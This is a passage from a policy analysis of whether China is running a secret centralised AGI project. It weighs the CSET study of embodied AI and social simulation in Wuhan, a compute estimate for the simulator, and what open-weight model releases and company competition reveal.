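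Shanghai AI Laboratory trains the InternLM models. Its 2024 report on InternLM2 describes tests of its training software on up to 1,024 accelerators. It is unclear how many chips the laboratory has now. It can also use partners' machines, as it did in its long-distance training experiments. Triolo thinks the laboratory may be the Chinese institution most technically able to test frontier models, but he finds little public evidence that it has legal authority to examine models from Alibaba, Tencent, DeepSeek or Zhipu before their release. A laboratory leading a national programme would need at least that much access.

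All three laboratories could be more important than their published clusters suggest, because a state institution could receive chips without an announcement. They also have security procedures and experience with Chinese hardware, which would make them natural hosts for a secret project. By contrast, according to Triolo, Beijing has left AI safety work to a network of laboratories, universities and standards bodies with overlapping responsibilities. He sees the same approach in its policies on chips, quantum technology and biotechnology.

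### The argument from Wuhan

Anyone who looks for an AGI project by searching for giant clusters assumes that AGI will come from ever larger models. The strongest challenge to this assumption is *Wuhan's AI Development* (Hannas, Chang and Chou, 2025), published by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University. The study argues that China's leading state-funded institutes are also pursuing AGI by other routes and have chosen Wuhan, a city of over 13 million people in central China, as the test site.

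The main alternative to language models, which learn from a fixed collection of text, is embodied AI, which learns by acting in a real or simulated environment and observing the results. Developers also give the system built-in values that motivate it to explore and, in the Chinese version, keep its behaviour in line with the party's wishes. Zhu Songchun, who heads the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, sums up the approach as "small data, big tasks". Other Chinese groups take ideas from brain science, and Wuhan has two centres for that work in the same development zone.

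Hannas and colleagues trace the Wuhan effort to two projects. In 2021 an institute of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, Huawei and a local development zone announced a platform to bring AI into the city's industry. The following year Peking University set up an institute in the same zone, with Zhu as chief scientist, to build a "large-scale social simulator", a simulated society of up to millions of people that officials could use to predict how residents would react to a policy or how a rumour would spread. The two efforts came together at a forum in October 2024.

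According to the study, the developers expect the system to help run factories and public services, learn from what people do in response, and so get better at running them. They expect this cycle to lead to AGI over time. Hannas and colleagues expect Beijing to extend the system to other cities if it succeeds.

The Wuhan projects need little compute compared with a frontier training run. Suppose the simulator contains a million people, each making 100 decisions a day, and each decision takes 1,000 tokens from a language model with 10 billion parameters:

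- tokens per day = 10^6 × 100 × 1,000 = 10^11
- calculation per day = 2 × 10^10 × 10^11 = 2 × 10^21 FLOP
- peak speed needed at 35% efficiency ≈ 66 PFLOPS

The Wuhan AI Computing Center alone had 400 PFLOPS in September 2024, enough for six such simulators, but it would need more than a century to train Grok 4. If embodiment leads to AGI, China would therefore have a state-backed AGI effort without centralised compute, and analysts who count accelerators and study satellite images could miss it.

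Part of this argument depends on a debatable translation. Hannas and colleagues translate 通用人工智能 as AGI in descriptions of the 2021 platform, but they also report that the platform's immediate aim was to spread AI through industry, science and commerce. By September 2024 the computing centre was serving 300 companies, and known uses of the city's machines include gene sequencing and satellite image analysis. The term can also be translated as "general-purpose AI", which would describe much of this at least as well. Zhu's work is different, because he does want to build a human-like mind, and China's national science foundation supports such research.

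Much of the evidence that the Wuhan route will work comes from the people building it. ChinaTalk's Skeptic notes that AI has a long history of research programmes that were meant to produce AGI but didn't work. A simulator that predicts how crowds behave could be useful for planning or surveillance without becoming generally intelligent. Its virtual residents might also just reproduce what a language model has learned from text, in which case the simulator would depend on the large models it is supposed to replace.

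Embodied AI may not escape the chip shortage either. Graylin thinks China leads in robot hardware and supply chains but is held back by software and training, the areas most exposed to limits on compute. DeepSeek seems to see embodiment as an addition to large models. It is raising billions for compute, and it also owns 2% of the robot maker Unitree and has agreed to lead a funding round for another robotics company, according to The Standard's *DeepSeek doubles funding round to 100bn yuan as valuation holds steady* (2026). At the January summit, Yao Shunyu, Tencent's leading AI researcher, said that people in China still preferred problems that others had shown to be solvable.

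The Wuhan study gives good reason to think China could have an AGI effort without a giant cluster. It is much weaker evidence that such an effort is close to success. Chinese companies know about embodied and brain-inspired research but still spend most of their money on large models.

### Competition and open models

China's leading developers still compete, and several of them publish their models' weights, the trained parameters that anyone can download and run. Zhipu released GLM-5.2 in June 2026, Moonshot Kimi K3 in July and DeepSeek V4.1-Flash in September. If one project had absorbed most of the country's researchers and chips, at least some of these companies would probably have fallen behind. Publishing weights also lets American companies study Chinese methods, which a government trying to win a secret race would not normally want.

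Kristy Loke, another contributor to the Asia Society collection, sees openness as a long-term strategy for China. Xi put openness at the centre of China's AI policy at the July conference, and she takes this as an implicit rejection of a race in which a few months' lead would be decisive. In her view, China gains influence and customers when foreigners build on its models. Graylin gives more weight to commercial motives. Chinese companies earn little from text chatbots at home, and a growing share of their revenue comes from abroad, where free models attract users. The two explanations are compatible, but companies may abandon openness if it stops being profitable.

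A developer could release a good model every few months while training a stronger one in private, so published models do not reveal what a company has kept back. The officials who discussed export limits in July were reportedly interested in unreleased models. Open weights are therefore evidence against a project that has taken over the whole industry, but much weaker evidence against a small secret team with its own chips.

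Beijing could also stop companies from releasing model weights openly, and do so very quickly. In November 2020 regulators halted the share sale of Ant Group, the financial company Jack Ma founded, two days before trading was due to begin. The sale would have been the largest in history. An order to stop publishing weights could take effect with the next model, although nobody could recall weights that users had already downloaded.

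Competition between the companies would take longer to end than the release of open weights. The government could order them to cooperate within a day, but their engineers would need months to combine software written for different chips, and founders such as Liang would have to accept a common leader. Customers and investors would notice in that time. Competition is therefore better evidence than open weights that no merger is under way, though neither shows what the leadership would do after a shock such as a sudden American breakthrough.

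A ban on exporting advanced models would keep Chinese technology at home but, if it applied equally to DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot, would leave them as rivals. It would not by itself mean that a merger had begun. An order to hand unreleased models to one of these companies, or to a state laboratory, would be much stronger evidence of a single programme.
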